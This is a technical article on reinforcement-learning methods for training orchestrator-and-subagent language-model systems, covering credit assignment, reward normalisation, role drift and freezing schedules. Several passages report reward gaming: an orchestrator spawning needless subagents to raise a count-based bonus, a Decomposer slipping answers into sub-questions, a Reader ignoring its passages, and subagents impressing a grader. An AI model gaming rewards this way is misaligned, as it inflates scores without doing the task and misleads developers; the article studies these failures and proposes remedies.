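The subagent's reward has terms for format, final correctness and an expert score. The format term is 1 if the orchestrator can parse the subagent's report, and the whole reward is zero if it can't. The subagent takes its final correctness term from the orchestrator's result. The expert score comes from a language model that grades how well the subagent carried out its subtask. The orchestrator's reward is 0.1 for format and 0.9 for correctness.

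With valid formats and expert scores of 0 and 1, the two difficult reports earn

- false Fiordland report: 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- correct Arthur's Pass report: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6

The correct report scores slightly higher. If the weights on final correctness and the expert score were swapped, the false report would score higher, 0.6 to 0.5. Hong and colleagues call the balance crucial. Too much weight on the final answer makes the gradients noisy, because a good subagent is penalized for failures elsewhere, while too much on the expert score lets subagents raise that score without helping the team.

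The trainer then subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated over all the subagent transcripts for the question. Accurate reports in successful rollouts earn 1.0, which pulls the mean up to about 0.72. Both difficult reports are below the mean, so the false one gets an advantage of −0.79 and the correct one gets −0.43. Training therefore discourages both reports, though it discourages the false one more strongly.

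Pooling the subagents creates another problem, because M-GRPO compares subagents that received different briefs, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same question. A subagent asked to find an obscure founding date may score below one with an easy lookup, even if it searched just as well. But M-GRPO can learn from questions that every rollout fails, where broadcasting can't. The team advantages are then all zero, but the expert scores can still distinguish good reports from bad ones.

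RAO can leave the team's result out of a subagent's reward altogether. Each instance gets a score between 0 and 1 for its own task, plus an optional bonus proportional to the share of its immediate subagents that succeeded. The trainer then subtracts the average final reward of the other rollouts from this reward to get the advantage, which has the right sign for both reports. For rollout 1, the others earned 0, 0 and 1, so the false report's advantage is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33. For rollout 2, the others earned 1, 0 and 1, so the correct report's advantage is 1 − 0.67 = +0.33.

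The weakness is that a subagent earns full reward for doing a pointless task well. An orchestrator can exploit this if its bonus depends on the number of subagents that succeed instead of the share. When Gandhi and colleagues used the number, the orchestrator launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the share kept training stable.

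M-GRPO and RAO both need a reliable grade for each subtask. Gandhi and colleagues run their controlled tests in a crafting game, where a program can check whether a subagent made the right item. For web research, they use a language model as the grader, as Hong and colleagues do. If that grader marked a confident but false report about Fiordland as correct, M-GRPO would give the report the full reward of 1.0 and RAO would give it a positive advantage.

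*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains a shared planner-worker network, instead bases credit on Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average difference a participant makes to the result across different combinations of the other participants. This ties credit directly to contribution, but estimating the values generally requires comparing outcomes with and without each participant's work.

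### Letting a judge block updates

LEAD-RL starts from the broadcast advantage and uses a judge only to block it. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the question, the reference answer, the brief, the report and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned. It doesn't see the orchestrator's final answer or whether that answer was correct, so it can't copy the outcome into its label.

A report is helpful (+1) if it gives accurate, supported information that advances the research, which includes ruling out a plausible wrong candidate. It is harmful (−1) if it makes a confident and seriously misleading claim. Any other report is neutral (0), including one that describes a cautious but failed search or gives a correct guess without evidence. If the judge's stated confidence in a helpful or harmful label is below 0.8, the trainer changes the label to neutral.

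For a report with label c in a rollout with team advantage A, the gate is

- g(c, A) = max(A, 0) if c = +1
- g(c, A) = A if c = 0
- g(c, A) = min(A, 0) if c = −1

The judge should label the Fiordland report harmful, which gives min(+1, 0) = 0, and the Arthur's Pass report helpful, which gives max(−1, 0) = 0. A report keeps its advantage when its label agrees with the outcome, so the misdated Arthur's Pass report in rollout 3 stays at −1 and helpful reports in rollout 4 stay at +1.

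A zero update is better than one in the wrong direction, but it doesn't discourage the false date or encourage the correct one. The gate does limit the harm from the judge's mistakes, because a wrong label can cancel a good update or let a bad one through but can't reverse an update's direction. A subagent that impresses the judge can avoid a penalty, but it gets a positive update only if the team succeeds. On BrowseComp, the gate scored about 2.5 points higher than broadcasting.

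When Wu and colleagues labelled the trained system's reports on BrowseComp, 31.5% were helpful and 9.9% harmful, which leaves nearly 59% neutral. The gate doesn't change the credit for neutral reports, so if training batches look similar, more than half of the reports receive broadcast credit. If the judge were only 70% sure that the Fiordland date was misleading, the false report would still get its +1. Subagents that hit a limit or never produce a report also count as neutral, so they can receive positive credit in a successful rollout. WideSeek-R1's filter excludes many such transcripts.

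The judge also needs a reference answer, so the method as described works only on questions whose answers the developer already knows. It receives at most 8,000 characters of evidence per report. After a long search, the passage that supports a true claim may not fit, and the report may then end up neutral.

The gate doesn't help the orchestrator, whose useful briefs in rollout 2 still get −1. WideSeek-R1, MATPO and M-GRPO have the same problem. RAO's bonus reduces it. With a bonus weight of 0.4 and three successful subagents, the orchestrator in rollout 2 would earn a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.

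### Weighting rollouts of different sizes

An orchestrator may launch three subagents in one rollout and ten in another. If every transcript counted equally, the larger rollout would contribute 11 transcripts to the update and the smaller one 4. Xu and colleagues link this imbalance to a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps launching subagents without improving the answer.

Their loss therefore averages twice, first over the tokens of each instance and then over the instances:

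loss for a rollout = (1/N) × sum over instances of (average token loss of that instance)

N is the number of instances in a rollout, including the orchestrator and all its subagents. Every rollout then has the same total weight, and adding subagents helps only if it raises the reward. MATPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole rollout, so an instance that writes more gets more weight.

LEAD-RL leaves the orchestrator's advantage whole and scales down the subagents':

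A_sub = w(t) × g(c, A) / max(1, n)

Here n is the number of subagents in the rollout whose gated advantage is not zero. The weight w(t) is 0.4 for the first 10% of training, falls to 0.2 by the 70% mark, and stays there. The subagents' combined weight never exceeds w(t), however many there are.

The formula greatly affects how much the orchestrator's text counts. The next table uses illustrative lengths of 2,000 tokens for the orchestrator and 6,000 for each subagent. The LEAD-RL rows apply when at least one subagent has a non-zero advantage.

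| Method | Orchestrator's share with 3 subagents | With 10 subagents |
|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1 | 25% | 9% |
| MATPO | 10% | 3% |
| LEAD-RL, early in training | 71% | 71% |
| LEAD-RL, late in training | 83% | 83% |

After training, WideSeek-R1 launched about 14 subagents per task, which would leave the orchestrator with roughly 7% of the weight. That may suit a system whose main difficulty is searching well, but decisions about how to split the task then have little direct influence on the shared network. LEAD-RL instead puts more emphasis on the orchestrator.

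As a side effect, LEAD-RL's division by n can also increase one subagent's penalty when another does better work. Suppose that in rollout 2 the judge labels the Arthur's Pass report helpful and the other two neutral. Early in training, the neutral reports get 0.4 × (−1) / 2 = −0.2 each. If one of those two were helpful instead, the remaining neutral report would get −0.4.

RAO weights agents by depth, so that all the orchestrators in a batch together count as much as all the subagents one level down. Gandhi and colleagues tested this weighting and the choice of reward together by training a 4-billion-parameter model on the crafting game for 100 steps.

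| Subagent's reward | Success without depth weighting | Success with depth weighting |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's final reward | 61% | 79% |
| Success at its own task | 75% | 89% |

The weighting added 14 to 18 points and the separate rewards added 10 to 14, so the weighting mattered at least as much here. The crafting game checks subtasks exactly, so the gain from separate rewards may be smaller where a fallible judge has to supply them.

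Roles with equal weights can still influence the shared network unequally. In the mathematics tasks of Zeng and colleagues, the roles that settled the final answer wrote much shorter outputs than the roles that solved the problem. When the trainer averaged the loss over each output's own tokens, as WideSeek-R1 does within each instance, the short outputs contributed far more than their proportional share of the gradient, and the solvers learned slowly. In one workflow, scaling each role's loss by that role's average output length let the shared network learn almost as fast as separate networks. A developer can detect this imbalance by measuring each role's share of the gradient during training.

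*SRPO* (2026) instead adjusts for the number of subagents in the limit that GRPO places on each update. For the K parallel outputs of one step, the trainer adds up how much each output's log-probability has changed since the network generated it, divides the sum by √K, and applies the limit to the result. If the changes are independent and similar in size, the spread of their sum grows with √K, so the division keeps the spread at the same scale for three subagents as for ten.

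### Filling a batch

When all roles share one network, batching is fairly simple. MATPO stacks the orchestrator's and subagents' transcripts into one large batch. Each LEAD-RL update covers 32 questions with four rollouts each, or about 128 orchestrator transcripts, plus up to 16 subagent transcripts per rollout.

M-GRPO's subagent network needs its own batch, but the number of subagent transcripts varies from question to question. Hong and colleagues fix the number with a procedure they call trajectory alignment. They set a target, d, large enough to cover about 99% of rollouts, and use d = 8. If a rollout has fewer than eight subagent transcripts, the trainer copies randomly chosen ones until there are eight. If it has more, the trainer drops the excess at random. Eight rollouts of a question therefore always supply 64 subagent transcripts, alongside 8 from the orchestrator.

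A rollout with three subagents needs five copies to reach eight transcripts. Each original transcript counts 8/3 times on average, but by chance one may count six times and the other two once each. A lone subagent's transcript counts eight times. Like the averaging in WideSeek-R1, alignment gives every rollout the same total weight, but it adds noise and discards some work the system has already generated. There is also nothing to copy when the orchestrator launches no subagents.

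Hong and colleagues found that training with alignment earned higher rewards than training without it. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from alignment, because the version without it was an earlier implementation that also trained on off-policy data, meaning transcripts generated by older weights.

The size of each role's batch can also affect how often its weights are updated. Zeng and colleagues gave each role its own adapter and took one optimiser step for every 512 transcripts. Three parallel workers shared an adapter and produced three times as many transcripts as the orchestrator, so their adapter was updated three times as often. M-GRPO's ratio of 64 to 8 could produce a larger imbalance if both servers used mini-batches of the same size. Setting each role's mini-batch size in proportion to its number of transcripts gives every network the same number of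 steps.

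## Why training becomes unstable and what steadies it

Moonshot froze its subagents to avoid ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training. *Kimi K2.5* argues that this separates learning to coordinate from skill at carrying out subtasks, which makes convergence more robust. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, describes a similar case for pairing a small trainable planner with a frozen executor, on the grounds that training both end to end adds noise that weakens the learning signal.

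Whether freezing the subagents helps depends on where the instability comes from. One source is noisy credit, when an update rewards or penalises text that had little to do with the result. Another is drift, or non-stationarity, when the other roles change while one is learning. The third is randomness, because a subagent can return a good report and then a bad one from the same brief. Freezing the subagents stops the drift and keeps their text out of the update, but the randomness remains.

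*Kimi K2.5* describes feedback from subagents as "delayed, sparse, and non-stationary", even though PARL freezes the subagents. A frozen subagent given the same brief draws its report from the same distribution every time. But other things change during training, including the orchestrator's briefs, live web pages and, when Moonshot switches from small subagents to larger ones, the subagents themselves.

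### Randomness that remains after freezing

Suppose an orchestrator always splits the national park question into the same three briefs. Each frozen subagent reports accurately 90% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all three reports are accurate. The system then succeeds in 0.9³ = 73% of rollouts. In a group of eight, about six rollouts get a positive advantage and two get a negative one, although the orchestrator sends identical briefs in all of them.

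If better briefs raised each subagent's accuracy to 95%, success would rise to 86%. That is a large improvement, but it takes about 20 rollouts of each version before the difference even equals its standard error. Training can still find the better briefs because the noise averages out over many questions, but it needs more rollouts than it would with perfectly consistent subagents.

A developer can run each set of briefs several times and average the rewards, which divides this part of the variance by the number of repeats but requires more subagent work. *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation, for a planner that writes a list of sub-goals and an executor that carries them out. While the planner is learning, the executor always picks its most likely next token (greedy decoding), so differences in reward come from the plans rather than from random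 token choices. This works best in simulators, where the same actions have the same effects. On the live web, search results would still vary. If the deployed executor samples its tokens, it will also be less predictable than the one the planner trained with.

### Noise from transcripts that did not matter

Co-training adds noise through the update itself. Take a shared network and a rollout with eleven transcripts, one from the orchestrator and ten from subagents, and suppose that only the orchestrator's transcript affects the result. Each transcript has a score gradient, s, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that transcript more likely. With broadcast credit, the update is

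g = A × (s₀ + s₁ + … + s₁₀)

where s₀ belongs to the orchestrator. A score gradient averages to zero over everything the network might have written. Since the ten subagents' text has no bearing on A, their terms still average to zero after multiplication by A. The whole expected signal comes from A × s₀.

The ten other terms do add variance. If the score gradients are independent and equal in size, eleven terms have eleven times the variance of one, so the noise grows by √11, or about 3.3, while the signal stays the same. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of 3.3, and it takes eleven times as many rollouts to recover it. (This treats the signal as small next to the noise, as it usually is in a single rollout.)

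Averaging over agents, as WideSeek-R1 does, divides the sum by 11, which shrinks the signal and the noise equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. Weighting the agents unequally can change the ratio. Early in training, LEAD-RL gives ten subagents a combined weight of 0.4, or 0.04 each, if none of their advantages is zero. The noise is then only 0.8% higher than with the orchestrator alone, but this weighting helps only when the orchestrator's transcript is the one that mattered. Using separate model parameters for each role keeps the subagents' gradient noise out of the orchestrator's update.

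The table compares the arrangements, with 1 as the ratio for an update on the decisive transcript alone.

| Arrangement | Orchestrator's transcript decides the result | One subagent's transcript decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-only training | 1 | 0 |
| Shared weights, equal weighting | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shared weights, LEAD-RL's early weighting | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Role-specific weights | 1, in the orchestrator's network | 0.32, in the subagents' network |

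Orchestrator-only training freezes the subagents. When a subagent decides the result of a rollout, that rollout provides no useful signal for training the orchestrator, but training still updates the orchestrator on the reward.

Real subagents usually have some effect on the result, so co-training is usually better than this calculation suggests. If k of the eleven transcripts each carried an equally strong signal in the same direction, the ratio would be k/√11. With four or more such transcripts, the joint update would be less noisy relative to its signal than an update on one of them alone. But the subagents' gradients may be correlated, since they come from one network doing similar work, and then their noise would grow faster than the square root of the number of transcripts.

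Recursive delegation worsens the problem. Xu and colleagues prevented WideSeek-R1's subagents from launching other subagents because, in their experience, this severely destabilised training. They blame the varying structure of the rollouts and the sharp increase in possible states. The number of transcripts may also contribute. If each of 14 subagents launched 14 more, a rollout would contain 211 transcripts, and equal weighting would leave the orchestrator with under 0.5% of the update. The noise around one decisive transcript would be 14.5 times what it is for that transcript alone, compared with 3.9 times in the two-layer system.

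Recursive training can be stable. RAO trained recursive agents successfully with separate rewards and depth weighting. WideSeek-R1 has neither, so a developer who wants deeper delegation should probably change how it assigns credit before adding another level of delegation.

### Roles with different reward distributions

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of unstable updates: GRPO uses one reward mean and one standard deviation for all roles. If some rollouts use a role more than other rollouts do, the rewards for that role's outputs can have a very different mean and spread from the rewards across all roles.

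Suppose a system makes five attempts at a question. Two succeed without a search, two succeed after one search each, and one fails after three searches. The group's mean reward is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −2. The search agent wrote five outputs, with advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −2, −2 and −2. These average −1, so the update mostly lowers the probability of whatever the search agent wrote.

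Feng and colleagues derive how much this enlarges the search agent's gradient. Apart from a correction that they expect to be small, the average squared size grows by the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Here μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and μₖ and σₖ are the same statistics over role k's outputs. In the example, μₖ is 0.4 and σₖ² is 0.24, so the factor is (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.16 = 2.5.

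Their remedy is to normalise each role's rewards with that role's own statistics:

A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

The search agent's advantages become +1.22 for the two outputs in successful rollouts and −0.82 for the three in the failed one. They average zero, and the factor returns to 1. If every rollout uses every role equally often, the two formulas give the same result. M-GRPO already normalises each role separately, and averaging over agents should also limit the mismatch. The mismatch can arise in orchestrator-only training too, if failed rollouts contain more orchestrator turns and the trainer weights every turn equally.

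Feng and colleagues tested the change on two systems. In the mathematics system, a solver proposes an answer and a verifier accepts it or sends it back for another attempt. In the search system, a verifier decides whether more evidence is needed, then calls either a search agent or an agent that writes the answer. The table gives average accuracy over each task's benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

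| Task and model | Single agent | Shared weights, GRPO | Shared weights, Dr. MAS | Separate weights, GRPO | Separate weights, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

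Dr. MAS did better in all eight comparisons. The paper's headline gains are 5.6% for mathematics and 15.2% for search, which match the relative improvements averaged over each task's four settings. The search figure depends heavily on one failed run, that of the 7-billion-parameter system with separate weights. Without that system, the gain is about 5%.

In that run, the norm (overall size) of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 and then became undefined. The system stopped calling the search agent and ended up performing far worse than the single agent. Each role had its own weights, so keeping the subagents' noise out of the orchestrator's update is not enough to stabilize training. A role can still receive badly scaled updates in its own network, and the rest of the system may then learn not to call it.

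In the same setting, Feng and colleagues tested the two parts of the normalisation separately. Using only each role's own mean raised accuracy from 28.0% to 39.1%, using only its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and using both raised it to 43.8%. The standard deviation of the rewards therefore seems to have mattered more than the mean.

Per-role normalisation changes the scale of updates but not how credit is assigned. If a role outputs a false date in a successful rollout, that output still gets a positive advantage if the role's other outputs scored lower. Feng and colleagues themselves list credit assignment as unsolved.

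### Drift between learning roles

Co-training can gradually create the same mismatch that can appear when a developer replaces the subagents after training. Each advantage measures how well a role worked with a partner that has since changed.

Jin and colleagues normally train their 7-billion-parameter system by updating the planner and the executor in alternating phases. When they updated both in the same step, success fell from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They attribute the drop to non-stationarity. However, the planner and executor share one network, so an update on the planner's text changes the executor even in the alternating version. Part of the benefit of alternating may come from clearer credit assignment, because the executor's phase compares attempts at the same plan.

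Other experiments had similar results, though their roles are less like an orchestrator and its subagents. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B to train two interdependent stages, a performer and a detector. Updating them together reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.4% to 35.3%, while updating them in turn raised it to 50.8%. In *Speculate While You Reason* (2026), an agent learns to act and to predict its own next tool call, and mixing the two kinds of update made training collapse early. Some of the interference came through the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Averages from one task distorted the first updates on the other, so clearing them at each switch made training steadier.

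*JoMoHa* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis of unstable training. One model, the Engineer, writes a program called a harness, which tracks a task and guides a second model, the Solver, in carrying it out. Both models learn from the Solver's result. When they took turns learning in long phases, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 78.5%, 48.5% and 31.5% over the next three stages.

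To find the cause, they took an earlier and a later Solver and tested each with no harness and with the same saved harness.

| | No harness | Saved harness | Effect of the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Solver | 82.5% | 78.5% | −4.0 points |
| Later Solver | 48.0% | 31.0% | −17.0 points |
| Change | −34.5 points | −47.5 points | −13.0 points |

The saved harness became 13 points more harmful as the Solver diverged from it, even though the harness itself did not change. In one task, the later Solver cleaned a sponge and put it on a cart in 14 turns without the harness. With the harness, it ran out of turns because a bug prevented the harness from registering that the sponge was clean, so the harness kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver had completed the task with the same faulty harness.

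When Wu, Lan and colleagues removed the harness, most of the decline, 34.5 points, remained, so the Solver itself had become worse. They suspect that it learned harmful behaviours from training with mismatched guidance, which fits the results but isn't the only possible explanation. If they are right, a developer who notices drift late can't repair the system just by pairing the roles differently.

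Their other experiments suggest that drift is manageable. Training the Solver with a frozen Engineer reached 90.5%, while updating both together from the start reached 88.5%. With four additions, joint training reached 97.0%:

- Each role's critic, the network that predicts its expected reward, gets a short description of the conditions it is working under.
- The trainer normalises the critics' targets separately for each role.
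- Each transcript counts for more if the partner's current weights would still be likely to produce the partner's side of the exchange, and for less if they would not.
- Every third round updates only the Solver, which gives it time to adapt.

Each of these alone raised the score to between 91.5% and 92.5%. On this evidence, freezing was slightly better than plain co-training but worse than co-training with measures against drift. An Engineer writes its program before the task starts and never reads a report, so the effect may be a different size for an orchestrator.

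The third addition matters most when transcripts are old. Xu and colleagues avoid old transcripts by waiting for a batch of rollouts to finish before each update. They chose this for stability, but it is slow. Generating rollouts takes up nearly 90% of the time in each training step, largely because a few rollouts take much longer than the rest.

### Drift that improves the score

Roles can also drift while accuracy rises and the gradients look healthy. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a system in which a 7-billion-parameter Decomposer splits a question into sub-questions and a much weaker Solver answers them. The Decomposer could see the supporting passages, and it learned to put the answer into its sub-questions. The share of sub-questions containing the answer rose from 14% to 60%, and tripled within a single pass through the training data.

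In a second system, a Reader had to answer from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues edited passages to imply the opposite answer and checked whether the Reader followed them. Its accuracy on this test fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance, as it came to rely on memory rather than the passage.

The proposed remedy, Role Anchor, compares the model's next-token probabilities under its role prompt and under a neutral prompt, and adds a penalty when training changes the difference. With Role Anchor, the rate at which the Decomposer inserted answers returned to about 14%, but 86% of the accuracy gained in training disappeared. The Reader's accuracy fell only from 44.7% to 38.0%. Whether the lost accuracy is acceptable depends on why the developer divided the work. A Decomposer that solves the problem itself saves no time through parallel work, and a Reader that ignores its passages will be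 wrong whenever the facts change.

Freezing the subagents would not prevent the Decomposer's shortcut, because an orchestrator with weak frozen subagents has the same incentive to work out the answer and put it in the brief if it has enough evidence.

### What to monitor

Most of these problems can go unnoticed if you track only overall accuracy and a single gradient norm. Four measurements are more informative, but the same reading can have different causes in the two designs.

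| Sign | With frozen subagents | With co-training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm spikes | Failed rollouts may contain many more orchestrator turns | One role's rewards may not match the shared baseline | Normalise rewards separately for each role, or give each rollout equal weight |
| Report quality falls | The briefs have probably become worse, or the tools have changed | The briefs or the subagents may have become worse | Improve the briefs; if the subagents are at fault, grade their reports or return to an earlier checkpoint |
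| Number of subagents falls towards zero or one | Serial collapse | Serial collapse, or a role that has broken down | Reward delegation early in training; repair the broken role first |
| Number of subagents climbs while accuracy stays flat | Spurious parallelism | The same, or larger rollouts dominating the update | Remove any bonus for launching subagents; average over agents |
| Critical path lengthens while accuracy stays flat | Vague or uneven briefs | Uneven briefs, or subagents that search for longer | Limit critical steps and split the longest brief; cap subagent turns |

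With shared weights, the optimiser combines all roles into one gradient, so the trainer has to calculate each role's gradient separately on a sample of transcripts. The factor from Dr. MAS gives an early warning with less computation, because it uses only the logged rewards and a count of each role's outputs. If a role's value is well above 1, the shared baseline is enlarging that role's updates.

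To find out why report quality has changed, a developer can save a set of briefs at the start of training and send them to the current subagents at regular intervals. If those reports stay good while reports from live rollouts get worse, the orchestrator's briefs are the likely cause. If both get worse, the subagents or their tools have changed. Running the current orchestrator with an earlier copy of the subagents then helps separate lost skill from a mismatch between the roles, as in the test with the saved harness.

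Quality checks should also cover the shortcuts that Cao and colleagues found. The developer can count how many briefs already contain the answer. To check reports, the developer can change a date on a page in a test environment and see whether the subagent reports the new date or one from memory.

More subagents or a longer critical path can also be signs of progress. During training, WideSeek-R1's averages rose from 7.2 to 14.1 subagents per task and from 2.9 to 6.2 turns per subagent. Its item score on WideSearch rose by 8.8 points, so the extra work was useful. If accuracy had stayed flat, the same increases would have been a reason to inspect the briefs and limit the number of turns.

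## What freezing rules out, and schedules that freeze only part of the time

Freezing the subagents removes one source of instability, but it also limits how good the system can become. Let J(o, w) be the average reward when orchestrator o works with subagents w, and let w₀ be the frozen subagents. Then

max over o of J(o, w₀) ≤ max over o and w of J(o, w)

The search on the right covers every pair on the left and many more, so its best result cannot be lower. Wu and colleagues object to freezing partly because it prevents the two roles from adapting to each other.

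Training the subagents may add little when their work is easy. *PARSER* (2026) is a system for long documents in which each subagent reads one chunk and a lead agent decides what to ask next. It trains only the lead agent, on the grounds that an off-the-shelf model already reads a chunk well enough.

The inequality compares the best possible results, which training may not reach. It also assumes that joint training can give each role its own weights. Orchestrator-only training pairs a new orchestrator with an old snapshot, and a single shared network may be unable to reproduce the behavior of both. Co-training with shared weights could therefore perform worse than orchestrator-only training even if it found the best shared network.

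### Briefs and workers that have to match

Suppose the orchestrator can write detailed or short briefs, and the workers can be literal (doing exactly what the brief asks) or exploratory (following their own leads). The system's success rate depends on the combination of brief and worker behavior.

| | Literal workers | Exploratory workers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed briefs | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Short briefs | 0.3 | 0.8 |

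Let p be the share of briefs that are detailed and q the share of the time that workers behave literally. The average success rate is

J = 0.8 − 0.3p − 0.5q + 0.6pq

and its slopes are

- for the briefs: 0.6 × (q − 1/2)
- for the workers: 0.6 × (p − 5/6)

Detailed briefs are therefore the better choice as long as workers are literal more than half the time, but workers do better by being literal only if more than five-sixths of the briefs are detailed.

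Training starts with half the briefs detailed and the workers' behaviour 80% literal, which gives a success rate of 0.49. With the workers frozen, success rises with the share of detailed briefs, so the orchestrator learns to write only detailed briefs and success reaches 0.58. If the workers then train against that orchestrator, they become fully literal and success rises to 0.60. Training the orchestrator again changes nothing, because switching to short briefs would lower success to 0.3.

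Simultaneous gradient ascent, which moves both probabilities in small steps along their slopes, ends at 0.80. At first the briefs become more detailed and the workers less literal. The workers have fallen to 50% literal when about 69% of the briefs are detailed, still below five-sixths. From then on short briefs work better too, and both probabilities fall to zero.

Starting from 90% literal behaviour, the same method ends at 0.60. The briefs now change faster, and five-sixths of them are detailed while the workers are still about 72% literal. Literal behaviour then becomes the better choice, so the probabilities of detailed briefs and literal behaviour both rise to one. When half the briefs are detailed at the start, the two outcomes are separated by a starting level of 83.3% literal behaviour.

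| Schedule | Final success from 80% literal | From 90% literal |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Workers only | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Alternating full optimisation, orchestrator first | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alternating full optimisation, workers first | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Simultaneous, equal speeds | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Simultaneous, workers at 0.4 times the orchestrator's speed | 0.60 | 0.60 |

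Real networks usually adjust something closer to the log-odds of a choice than its probability. Just switching the example to gradient ascent on the log-odds moves the dividing line to about 79.5%, so the run that started at 80% literal ends at 0.60 instead of 0.80. Real training also has sampling noise, and one weight can affect many behaviours at once. The example shows that the schedule and the starting point can decide the result, but it doesn't show which schedule will work best for a particular model.

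### Why improvement can stop at the wrong pair

Game theorists call this a common-payoff game, because every player receives the same reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. As *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* (2025) explains, the best joint strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse. In the example, detailed briefs with literal workers form an equilibrium at 0.60, and short briefs with exploratory workers form a better one at 0.80. Both roles must change to get from the first to the second, and either change alone lowers the reward.

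This limits what alternating training can guarantee. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system in which one agent plans and another solves the problem. If each update improves one agent while the other is fixed, and never lowers the joint reward, repeated updates approach a point that neither agent can improve alone. That point could be the 0.60 pair. The guarantee also assumes accurate, carefully limited updates, which practical methods such as GRPO only approximate.

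Exploration can make the better pair of actions harder to find. In the Climbing game, a standard test for multi-agent learning, two players each choose A, B or C. In the version used by *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they earn 11 if both choose A but −30 if one chooses A and the other B. Against a partner who chooses at random, A earns −6.3 on average, so a learner soon stops choosing it. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran this kind of game 50 times per method, and the learners settled on a worse pair of actions with either separate critics or a central one. The central critic could estimate the value of the best pair, but each player's update still averaged over its partner's current behavior. The central critic in Zhang's regime C might therefore not solve this problem.

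Shared weights add another restriction. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) give the example of two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one to work. The taxis earn 2 if they take different groups and 1 if they both go to the same one. If both must follow the same strategy, their best option is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, although together they could earn 2 by agreeing to split up. They prove that any local optimum among such shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, though several might gain by changing together.

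An orchestrator can avoid the taxi problem by sending each subagent a different brief. If it sends two subagents the same brief, they can divide the search only by chance.

All of these results assume that every role shares one reward. Hong and colleagues also grade M-GRPO's subagents on their own reports, so a subagent might raise its own reward by changing in a way that hurts the team. The pair with the best final answers may therefore be unstable.

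### Refreshing the frozen snapshot

If the orchestrator and its frozen subagents started from the same model, a developer can periodically update the subagents to the orchestrator's latest weights. The subagents stay fixed between updates, and the orchestrator trains with a model close to the one that will fill both roles at deployment.

A refresh passes on only the side effects that the orchestrator's updates had on the model's behavior as a subagent, without training the subagents to be better workers. Suppose orchestrator-only training has raised success to 0.58 in the example, and the updated model is 40% literal as a worker. Success falls to 0.54 after the refresh. Short briefs now work better than detailed ones, and the next phase raises success to 0.60. If the updated model had been 60% literal instead, success would have fallen to 0.56 and the orchestrator would have kept its detailed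 briefs.

The documented cases are only partial matches. The switch to larger subagents in *Kimi K2.5* was meant to save compute, and Moonshot has not published a comparison of results with and without the switch.

*Visual Parallel Search* (2026) refreshes far more often. In its system, a main agent sends parts of a large image, called tiles, to subagents. The trainer runs several attempts by the main agent at each question and, separately, several subagent attempts at each of a set of tile prompts, which usually come from a fixed dataset. It makes one combined update on both sets of attempts, then refreshes the snapshot that generates the next ones. So the subagents are frozen for only one update at a time, and unlike in a pure refresh schedule, they are also trained on their own attempts.

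This arrangement also avoids M-GRPO's problem of comparing subagents that received different briefs, since every attempt in a subagent group answers the same prompt. But a fixed set of tile prompts cannot follow changes in the main agent's requests. One variant takes tiles from the main agent's own calls, which should reduce that mismatch. The paper's pilot experiment tests a reward for finishing the task, so it does not show whether frequent refreshes help.

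Refreshing is worth trying when one set of weights must play both roles after training, but updating on the subagents' transcripts would take too much compute or be too noisy. A developer should repeat the saved-briefs test before each switch and keep training the orchestrator after the last switch.

### Alternating which role learns

Alternating training updates both roles, but it holds one fixed while the other learns. If the roles have separate weights, each learner has a stable partner during its phase. Roles that share one network have a stable partner only if the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the network to fill the partner's role.

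In the single-turn version of ReMA, Wan and colleagues use two copies of the same model and switch between them. The problem-solving agent learns from whether its answer is correct. The planning agent learns from the average correctness of the answers that follow its plan, with a penalty if it puts an answer in the plan. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Better of two single-agent training methods | Alternating training |
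|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.1% | 25.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
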